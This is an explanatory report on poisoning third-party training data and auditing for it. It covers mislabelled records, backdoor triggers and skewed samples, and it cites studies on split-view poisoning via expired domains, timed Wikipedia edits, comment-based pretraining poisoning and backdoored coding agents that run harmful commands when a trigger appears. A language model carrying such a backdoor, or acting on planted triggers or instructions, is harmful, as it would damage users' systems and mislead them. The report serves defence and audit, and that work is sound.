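# Manipulated third-party training data: mislabelled records, backdoor triggers and skewed samples, and how to audit for them

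## How training data shapes a model, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model later behaves. The risk is greatest where one organisation trains a model on data that another has collected, labelled or generated. This arrangement is common because many organisations cannot afford to gather and label everything themselves, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. A supplier can change the model's behaviour by altering the data, without access to the model itself.

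A supplier can poison training data in three main ways, all of which can occur in the same dataset. It can attach wrong labels to records, so that the model learns wrong answers for similar inputs. It can pair a trigger, such as a small mark in an image or an unusual phrase in a text, with an answer it chooses, so that the model gives that answer whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. Or it can supply only accurate, correctly labelled records, but select them so that together they misrepresent the population.

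### Records, labels and loss

A training set consists of records. For a spam filter, each record is an email message with a label, "spam" or "legitimate", that somebody has assigned to it. Suppose a training set has ten messages. Four contain the word "prize", and all four are spam. Of the other six, one is spam and five are legitimate. A filter that looks only for that word has two adjustable numbers: q, the probability of spam it assigns to a message with "prize", and the probability it assigns to a message without it.

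Training means choosing those two numbers so that the filter errs as little as possible on the ten records. A loss function measures the error on a single record. A usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the record's label. If q is 0.9, a "prize" message with the label "spam" costs 0.11, and one with the label "legitimate" costs 2.30. The training procedure averages these costs over all n records,

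L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n,

and looks for the settings that make L smallest. In this tiny case the best q is simply the share of "prize" messages that carry the label "spam", which is 4 out of 4. For messages without the word, the best probability is 1 in 6. The filter blocks anything above one half.

Now suppose somebody relabels three of the four "prize" messages as legitimate. The best q drops from 1 to 1/4, and the filter delivers every "prize" message to the inbox. The training still works as designed, because it gives each record the same weight in the average whether or not the label is honest. A supplier could produce the same q without falsifying anything, by picking from a larger mailbox one real spam message with the word and three real messages about a school prize-giving. A modern neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers and takes in far more than one word,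 but it also learns by lowering an average over records.

A flexible model can memorise its training records, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will work on new data. Developers therefore hold back some records, called the test set, and count how often the trained model gets them right. This check is reliable only if the test records resemble the data the model will receive in use, an assumption that poisoning undermines.

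Language models learn in stages that use different kinds of records, and attackers can poison the data at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, so the text itself supplies the labels. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set, often prompts paired with good answers. Preference data record which of several answers to a prompt people judged better. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then use its scores to guide the first model's training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, describes the pretraining text as plentiful but poor in quality and the later sets as small but good. It cites an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters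 may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, far more than any team could read. The later sets are short enough to read, but developers may deliberately draw them from a large number of people.

### What counts as poisoning

The NIST taxonomy defines a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". A supplier who only chooses which true records to hand over does neither, so skewed samples do not strictly meet the definition. However, the school prize-giving shows that they can leave a buyer with the same broken filter.

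The definition also requires an adversary, but a dataset rarely comes with evidence of anyone's intentions. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice. A tired annotator can produce the same wrong label as a bribed one, and much of what an auditor can do applies to both kinds of error.

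Evasion attacks and indirect prompt injection resemble poisoning but need different remedies. In an evasion attack, somebody alters the inputs to a finished model, for instance by adding faint noise to an image so that the model misreads it. In indirect prompt injection, a related attack on language models, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read while in use. Poisoning, unlike these attacks, changes the model itself, and *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, gives this as the reason its effects can last. A backdoor attack involves both poisoning and altered inputs, because the attacker first plants a trigger in the training data and later has to present it in an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control of both training and test data.

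Model poisoning means tampering with the model's parameters directly. A company is exposed to it when it downloads a ready-made model or pays an outsider to do the training. The risk is narrower if the company runs the training itself on somebody else's data, because an attacker can then reach the model only through the records.

Data drift happens when the world changes and the training data go out of date, for example when a new kind of malware appears or a data feed switches from miles to kilometres. The NSA offers a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt change suggests that someone is interfering. The rule helps with a running system that keeps taking in new data. It gives little help with an inherited dataset, because a model that learned from poisoned records before its launch has behaved the same way from its first day, so there is no earlier, clean behaviour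 to compare it with.

Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. A data supplier already has much of that control.

### What the supplier can change, wants and knows

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what they assume the attacker can do. For a data supplier, it covers three questions.

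The first is what the supplier can change. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) separates attackers who can alter only the labels, only the content of the records, or both. An annotation contractor may be able to alter only the labels. Attackers can alter only the content when someone else assigns the labels. For example, they can submit files to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus software labels them. Content-only poisoning, in which every label is correct for its record, is called clean-label poisoning. A supplier of a finished dataset can alter both labels and content. It can also add new records or leave records out, though the paper's three-way split does not mention leaving records out. If the supplier adds p poisoned records to n honest ones, the poisoning rate is p / (n + p).

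What the supplier wants is the question around which NIST builds its classes, adapting a scheme from Cinà and colleagues:

- **Availability poisoning** makes the model worse across the board. An early case from 2008 was aimed at spam filters. The attackers' spam contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and a filter that learned from it began to block legitimate mail.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs. A variant aims at a whole subgroup, such as all records that share certain features, and needs a number of poisoned records in proportion to the subgroup's size.
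- **Backdoor poisoning** plants a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears.

For generative models, the taxonomy adds the aim of enabling misuse. For instance, a planted phrase might switch off a chatbot's refusals. An attacker may also want behaviour that is hard to call an error. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers attackers who want a model to repeat particular claims or recommend particular things. Terminology varies, and many papers also call backdoors "targeted".

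Researchers make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows about the training. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned data, assumes the attacker knows the model's exact architecture, the training objective, the sources of the data and every detail of the filter. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes an attacker who can rewrite the dataset at will but knows nothing beyond it. The attacker in the propaganda paper cannot tell which of their web pages will end up in the training set. Full knowledge, which researchers call the white-box assumption, is rarely realistic, but it is useful for testing defences because a defence that survives a fully informed attacker should survive a less informed one.

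Keeping a model secret gives an organisation little protection against poisoning. An attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against that. Cinà and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, such attacks are highly likely to work on the secret model too. However, some attacks on specific inputs require the attacker to know those inputs in advance.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

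Experiments on poisoning usually report two numbers. Clean accuracy measures how well the model does its ordinary job:

clean accuracy = (untampered test inputs that the model gets right) / (all untampered test inputs).

Attack success rate measures how well the attacker's plan works. For a backdoor, the researcher adds the trigger to test inputs whose correct answer is not already the one that the attacker wants, and counts:

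attack success rate = (triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer) / (all triggered inputs).

If there is no trigger, the chosen inputs or subgroup take the place of the triggered inputs. For a language model, someone has to judge whether the text shows the intended behaviour. Researchers also track other things, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sets out seven metrics, including stealthiness.

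A model can have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Suppose a tester runs a spam filter on 1,000 ordinary messages, half of them spam. The filter lets 20 spam messages through and blocks 20 legitimate ones, so its clean accuracy is 96%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 500 spam messages, and 495 of them reach the inbox. The attack success rate is 99%, whereas only 4% of the spam got through without the trigger. The first test didn't reveal the backdoor because none of the 1,000 messages contained the trigger. Even if two of the spam messages had contained it by chance, the filter's accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.2 percentage points.

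In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits or clothing, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the images. In every condition, the backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. For a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on digits with 5% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.75% to 94.80%, while the backdoor worked every time.

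Random wrong labels were easier to notice, though not always. With 20% of the labels wrong, one classifier's accuracy on digits fell from 90.05% to 83.00%, but the random forest lost less than one percentage point. The models were small, the trigger was plainly visible, and even the lowest poisoning rate meant 400 poisoned images, so these results are of little use for estimating how few records an attacker needs. They do show that a model can score well on ordinary inputs and still have a backdoor that works nearly every time.

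An auditor has two disadvantages compared with these experimenters. Computing an attack success rate requires knowing or guessing the trigger, which the experimenters had chosen themselves. They had also kept their test images clean, whereas a buyer who receives a single file from a supplier and sets part of it aside for testing cannot be sure that part is clean.

Suppose the file holds 10,000 messages, and 300 of them come from a fraudulent sender but are labelled "legitimate". If the buyer tests filters on a random fifth of the file, about 60 of those 2,000 messages will carry the false label. A filter that has learned to accept the sender's messages will be marked correct on all 60, while one that rightly blocks them will be marked wrong and appear three percentage points worse. A buyer who relies on the scores will therefore choose the poisoned model. The NSA advises keeping training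 and evaluation sets free of overlap, which is sound practice but doesn't help here, because both sets carry the same false labels. Any group of people the supplier left out of the file will also be missing from both sets. Messages that the buyer gathers and labels independently could expose the fraudulent sender and the missing group, but probably not a backdoor trigger, because honest messages seldom contain one.

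## How manipulated records enter third-party datasets

A dataset usually passes through several hands before an organisation trains on it. One person writes the text or takes the photograph, others gather and label it, a company or a volunteer packages the result, and a server stores it until the buyer downloads it. Most of these people can alter only part of the dataset. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that poisoned data can come through this supply chain or from an intruder who has already broken into the organisation's own systems. Ordinary security measures mostly deal with the intruder. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, concludes that access controls and encryption are the wrong remedy for poisoned training data. They keep outsiders away from a file but do nothing about records that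 were poisoned before the buyer received it.

### Labellers, vendors and repositories

Dishonest paid labellers can flip labels, but only on the records they are assigned. If the organiser gives each record to three people and takes the majority answer, one dishonest person cannot decide any label alone. Crowdsourcing weakens that protection, because one person may hold several accounts. Labellers also have more influence over language model data. A contractor who writes the answers for a fine-tuning set controls the content of the records, and one who ranks answers shapes the preference data.

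A vendor that sells a finished dataset can change any part of it. Even an honest vendor may deliver manipulated records, since vendors buy data from subcontractors and scrape the web. Sherman advises buyers to "Know Your Supplier" by making sure that every company upstream has adequate security practices. This should help against careless suppliers, but a dishonest one could pass the same checks.

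Public repositories such as Hugging Face let people upload their own datasets, including altered copies of well-known ones. In PoisonGPT, an exercise recorded in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), researchers edited a language model's parameters so that it gave a false answer about the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the original's name with one letter missing. Its accuracy on a benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the researchers disclosed what they had done. The exercise involved a model rather than a dataset, but a mistyped name could lead someone to the wrong dataset just as easily.

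### Lists of links and snapshots

Very large image datasets are often too big, or too risky under copyright and privacy law, to distribute as files. Instead, the maintainer publishes a list of image web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. The captions are fixed when the list is made, but each image is whatever its address returns on the day of the download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that exploits this difference, called split-view poisoning. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and serve new images from the old addresses. The attacker cannot edit captions or add lines to the list, but every later download will include the new images.

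In 2023, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists with hundreds of millions of entries each, would have cost $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M. Older lists had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% for LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

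To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The trained model assigned a chosen image to the class they wanted 60% of the time.

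Attackers can also exploit the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots rather than the live site. Wikipedia copied its articles for these snapshots in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could edit the article just beforehand, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if somebody reverted it soon afterwards. The team made no edits themselves, but used the history of past edits to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. In practice, rate limits and blocked accounts would keep an attacker from poisoning anything close to those shares of the encyclopedia.

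Dataset maintainers fixed part of the problem. Six of the lists now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the most popular downloading program now has an option to check it. The check also rejects images that websites have resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons, which happens often. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in random order or hold each snapshot back while moderators correct it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, did not include hashes.

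### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a language model's pretraining text, most of which comes from general web crawls, especially Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Site owners can put any text on their own pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, examines whether an attacker who owns no pages could get text into training data by commenting on other people's. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities: that the attacker can place a comment on a page, that the comment survives when software converts the page to plain text, and that the page then passes the filters developers use to discard poor text.

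The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they took archived pages and replaced existing comments with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, then processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments. The filters were much harsher. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed rules on such things as length and repetition, 40.4% passed a check for English and 47.1% passed a quality score, which leaves 5.5%. The product is

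0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages.

That share is larger than it may look, because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Some backdoor experiments have needed only 250 poisoned documents. An attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 through at this rate, of which roughly 6,300 would have comments.

The 3.4% is probably too high, since a page may show comments without letting a stranger add one. Of the 372,883 pages with comments in the study's breakdown, only 84,429 (23%) had a form that accepted posts without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the final figure falls to about 0.03%. Websites may also block automated posting, and commercial developers may filter their data differently. The poison made little difference to whether pages passed the filters, as pages with their natural comments passed only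 slightly more often, at 7.2%. The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise the poisoned comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve.

Automated advertisements did not offer a similar way to insert text into Common Crawl, even though advertisers pay to put their words on other people's pages. A page with automated advertising contains an empty slot and a script that fetches the advertisement when a reader opens the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the script. Of more than a million advertising units in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but 75.9% of the units appeared in separate frames whose content the browser keeps out of the host page. A few units put text in the page itself,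 but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

In a second experiment, the team tested whether poisoned text in a dataset changes the model trained on it. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna). For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges by hand, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They scored a model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety data. The table shows how far the scores rose above those of clean models of the same size when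 poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Rise after pretraining (percentage points) | Rise remaining after clean fine-tuning (percentage points) | Share of the effect that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

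Pretraining shifted models of every size by about the same amount, but fine-tuning removed more of the shift from the larger ones. The one or two points left in the largest models may be noise, since there were only 20 test exchanges for each pair of companies. Lower doses also worked before fine-tuning. Poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised the largest model's score by 11.2 points, of which 2.3 remained after fine-tuning. At the 0.1% dose, the researchers also tried poison that a filter for chat transcripts would miss because it had no conversation markers. It shifted the pretrained models almost as much, but fine-tuning erased its effect on the largest.

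The study's 0.13% figure is not directly comparable with its doses, because it is a share of documents, while the doses are measured in tokens. A comment takes up only a small part of most pages. If the average page had 750 words, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up less than 0.007% of the text, and the attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach even that.

Another experiment found the opposite relation between model size and survival. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned to make the models run a harmful command when a certain kind of ordinary file path appeared in a request. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.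 Each model had 32 attempts at every test request, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt produced the command. The success rate was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion and 92.7% for the 4-billion. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5% even in the largest model.

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The two studies differ in several other ways, however, which makes it hard to tell why their results diverge. One planted a general preference and the other a triggered command, and Hu and colleagues used three stages of clean training rather than one. Even so, a buyer should not rely on clean fine-tuning to remove poison from a large model.

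### Data written by another model

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Anyone who controls the generating model, its instructions or the material it reads can influence the records. Developers often have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which can remove some kinds of poison. *Computational Propaganda* reports that when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages, planted trigger strings survived in 6.7% of documents and deliberately garbled answers in 1.2%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, presumably because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning.

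Coding agents learn partly from trajectories, which are step-by-step logs of a model working on a task, including each command and its result. Another model, the "teacher", often produces these logs. An outsider who controls a web page that the teacher reads can hide harmful instructions in it. If the teacher follows them, the harmful action enters the log as an example for the coding agent to imitate. This can happen even if the company that assembles the dataset acts honestly.

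Microsoft published research on poisoned training data for coding agents in November 2026. The post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can let an attacker run code on a user's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that shares three authors with the post, reports a test of such an attack. The researchers altered some of the trajectories in a fine-tuning set so that a trigger in the result of a tool, such as a file search, would make the agent issue a harmful command. They tested the attack on two openly available models, with three programs for running coding agents and three kinds of damage, and its highest success rate was 96.2%.

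The attacker in these experiments has more power than a data supplier, because they also run the training and publish the finished model. Fine-tuning on the poisoned trajectories made the models worse at coding, so the team repaired them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Some poisoned models then beat the clean originals on standard tests, which would give users a reason to choose them. Someone who supplied only the data could not make that repair, so a drop in coding scores might reveal the poisoning. However, a buyer might make the repair unknowingly by running its own reinforcement learning, which in these experiments left the backdoor in place. The attack almost never worked unless the poisoned trajectories included reasoning text that openly acknowledged the trigger, and an auditor can search for such text.

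### Incidents outside the laboratory

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes case studies of both real attacks on AI systems and realistic exercises by researchers (MITRE, 2024). It lists Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains as an exercise, according to *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, a page on PromptRiskDB, which republishes the ATLAS records.

The closest public example to a real poisoned third-party dataset dates from 2020. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had been uploaded to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time, and their text strings showed that they were all equivalent. Security companies use shared samples to build their detectors, so a flood of near-copies could distort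 what those detectors learn. ATLAS classes the case as an incident by an unknown attacker. The upload pattern is suspicious, but it does not establish how much any detector got worse.

Poisoned data harmed Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, but it came directly from Tay's users rather than from a third-party dataset. According to PromptRiskDB, users coordinated to send Tay racist and offensive messages, and it learned from those conversations and began to repeat the abuse to other people. Nisos, a security company, lists attacks on Gmail's spam filter alongside Tay as real examples of poisoning, but that filter also learns from its own users.

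Other reports use "poisoning" for different attacks. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a software package that contained code for stealing login credentials. The attack did not involve training data. Trend Micro, a security company, says that a case it submitted to ATLAS is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but describes the target as a model hosted in the cloud. Without evidence that someone trained a model on altered records, the case is at most an unconfirmed report of data poisoning.

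Nobody seems to know how common data poisoning is. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, says that none of the surveys or analyst reports checked for it gave an incidence figure. The guide still calls the threat "no longer theoretical", citing malware in a popular model repository and a laboratory study of medical text. Neither case involved a poisoned dataset harming a deployed model. If a vendor does survey affected companies, the results will depend on how the question is worded, since a manager might count malware, prompt injection or bad data as "poisoning". Even a well-worded survey would miss attacks that companies hadn't noticed.

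No public report confirms that a poisoned third-party dataset has harmed a deployed model. The best evidence that such attacks are rare comes from Carlini and colleagues, who looked for signs that anyone had used their method. In CC3M, they searched for domains that had changed both owner and images since the dataset's list of image URLs was published. They found one, and its new owner was a domain speculator who served an advertisement in place of every image. A similar search of LAION-400M, with checks on a few thousand domains, found nothing malicious. These searches covered only two datasets and one method of attack, and the team had the original images only for CC3M.

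Beyond those searches, the absence of reports is weak evidence. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so a company may use a poisoned model for years without noticing. If it does notice something odd, it may be unable to tell a planted record from an honest mistake, and it has little to gain from publicity. Reporting is also new. MITRE launched its site for sharing AI incidents only in September 2024. Still, poisoned datasets may be rare, because criminals have faster methods. The malicious releases that Kovacs describes stole credentials as soon as a user started Python, so the attackers did not have to wait for anyone to train a model.

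## Mislabelled records

Changing a label is the simplest way for a supplier to manipulate training data, because it does not require altering the record's content. It is also easy to mistake for carelessness, since datasets from honest suppliers contain many wrong labels too.

### Four sources of doubtful labels

A record is mislabelled if nearly all competent people following the dataset's labelling rule would give it a different label. The threshold is "nearly all" because some records have no settled answer.

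A label that an auditor doubts may be a random slip, a systematic mistake, a contested label or a deliberate flip. A random slip, such as a click on the wrong button, has nothing to do with the record's content. A systematic mistake recurs whenever the same circumstances do. For example, a program that extracts diagnoses from hospital reports might treat "no sign of pneumonia" as a diagnosis of pneumonia every time. A contested label is one on which competent people disagree. A deliberate flip is made by someone who knew the right answer.

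Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia in a chest X-ray with a faint shadow. If the label is meant to record what the image shows, it is contested, and neither answer is wrong. If it is meant to record whether the patient had pneumonia, and a later test rules that out, then "pneumonia" is wrong even though nobody was careless. A buyer who receives the images without the labelling rule cannot tell which case applies.

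Annotators can disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a study of camera images graded by visibility, the reference annotator relabelled 232 images after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. The annotator was much more consistent in separating good visibility from poor. Of the 161 images that received a visibility grade both times, 89% stayed in the same one of those two categories.

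Labellers can reasonably disagree about many records in preference data. If one answer to a question is brief and the other thorough, for example, neither choice is a mislabel. But a dishonest labeller could choose the longer answer in every such pair. An auditor who checked the pairs one at a time would find no wrong label, yet the model would learn that longer answers are better.

Contested pairs can only be identified if several people have labelled the same pair, and few datasets keep those separate labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the preferences of crowdworkers and experts, used a dataset in which two people from each group had judged every pair. The study could not use two other well-known datasets because one had a single participant for each conversation and the other came with combined scores that did not identify the labellers.

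### Why chosen flips do more than random ones

In the spam filter example, messages are of the same type if they look alike to the filter. If q is the true probability that a message of a given type is spam, the filter should block that type when q is above one half.

Suppose labellers flip each label with probability r, whichever class it belongs to. The messages labelled "spam" are then the spam whose labels survived, q(1 − r), plus the legitimate messages whose labels flipped, (1 − q)r. Their share is

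q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = (1 − 2r)q + r.

This equals 0.5 when q = 0.5, whatever the value of r, and it rises with q as long as r is below 0.5. A filter trained on these labels therefore blocks the same types of message as before. With r = 0.2, a type that is 90% spam appears to be 74% spam, which is still enough to block it.

Now suppose somebody flips labels only from "spam" to "legitimate". The share labelled "spam" becomes (1 − r)q, which exceeds one half only if

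q > 1 / (2(1 − r)).

With r = 0.2 the threshold is 0.625, so the filter now lets through every type of message that is between 50% and 62.5% spam. If half of all messages are spam, flipping a fifth of the spam labels changes 10% of all labels, while the random flips changed 20% and did not move the threshold. An attacker can do more with the same number of flips by concentrating them on one type of message or one subgroup.

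The calculation assumes unlimited data, a model that learns only the share of "spam" labels for each type of message, random flips that fall evenly on all types, and a filter that blocks at a threshold of 50%. The threshold matters a lot in practice. A cautious filter might block only messages that are at least 90% likely to be spam. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, no type of message can appear to be more than 80% spam, so that filter would block nothing.

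Random flips also do more harm when data are limited. If a fraction r of labels is flipped at random, the distance between the apparent share of spam and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2r, which leaves 60% of the true distance when r is 0.2. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of records, so the filter then needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many records to judge a close case equally well. A model that memorises training records and copies the label of the most similar one also copies its errors. At the same flip rate, it would be wrong on about 20% of new messages even if spam and legitimate mail were perfectly distinct.

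### Random and chosen flips in experiments

Khan and Abusaqer, cited above, tested random label flips and backdoors on the same images and classifiers. One classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points at each poisoning rate. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

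| Images | Classifier | Accuracy without poisoning (%) | Loss from random flips at 5%, 10%, 20% | Loss from a backdoor at 5%, 10%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40, 4.15, 7.05 | −0.05, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 2.75, 3.55, 4.95 | 0.70, −0.15, 1.15 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.75 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.75 | −0.05, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90, 3.20, 5.00 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.95 |
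| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 5.15, 6.60, 6.00 | 0.50, 0.25, 3.30 |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.55 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.00, 0.70, 0.10 |

Flipped labels reduced accuracy more than the backdoor did in 17 of the 18 comparisons, though differences of less than a point may be chance, since each test used 2,000 images and a single random seed. The flips were spread over nine wrong classes, so even with 20% of labels flipped, the correct label was by far the most common for each class. With unlimited data, the flips should have done almost no harm. But the two linear classifiers lost 5 to 7 points at that rate, probably because 8,000 images were too few to average out the errors. The random forest combines the votes of 100 trees, which may be why it lost almost no accuracy.

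Nobody chose these label flips to do damage, so the results do not show that label attacks are weak. Each class had about 800 training images, so an attacker could have relabelled every image of one digit as another by changing only 10% of the labels.

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controlled some of the training data could subvert an SVM, and proposed a mathematical correction to make it more robust. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip. They trained a linear SVM on 100 artificial records and flipped 20 labels each time. The clean classifier had an error rate of 1.8%, and random flips raised it only to 1.9%. Flipping the records closest to the boundary, where a careless labeller might also make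 mistakes, raised it to 6.9%. Flipping the most clear-cut records raised it to 9.5%, and choosing flips with an algorithm that predicted how the classifier would change raised it to 21.8%.

The team also measured how many flips it took to make a classifier no better than guessing, using ten real datasets with 300 training records from each. For the linear SVM, random flips had to reach between 37% and 48% of the labels, not far below the one half in the idealised calculation. Flips chosen by the algorithm had to reach between 17% and 43%. An SVM with a curved, more flexible boundary failed much sooner, after 12% to 47% random flips or 4% to 23% chosen ones. It generally withstood a higher percentage of flips with more training records, so the lowest figures may not apply to large datasets. The algorithm also had access to the whole training set, as a supplier would. Xiao and colleagues found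 that the correction Biggio and colleagues had proposed helped against random flips but gave little protection against chosen ones.

### Wrong labels in honest datasets

An auditor has to look for deliberately changed labels among ordinary errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, which contains doodles. An algorithm flagged suspicious records, and five crowdworkers reviewed each one, or each one in a sample if there were too many. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, only 51% of the flagged records were mislabelled. The workers did not review the other records, so the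 true rates are probably higher.

Northcutt's team found label errors in 5.8% of the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the same set more thoroughly in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and put the figure at about 12%. They also found that 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label and 3.8% had none. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports similar shares, about 40% and 5%, for 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

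Datasets that nobody has cleaned can contain far more labelling errors. Northcutt's team confirmed errors in 0.54% of the test labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *LARP* (2025) reports that when other researchers collected new labels from crowdworkers for images in the same set, 17.23% of the first labels they received were wrong. An inherited dataset with one unchecked label per record may have an error rate closer to 17.23%.

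Some labelling errors are omissions. Pascal VOC is a dataset of photographs in which people drew boxes around objects and named them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) detected 1,835 missing boxes, 1,120 badly placed boxes and 29 boxes with the wrong name in the Pascal VOC training images. An auditor who checked only the names would have caught about 1% of these errors.

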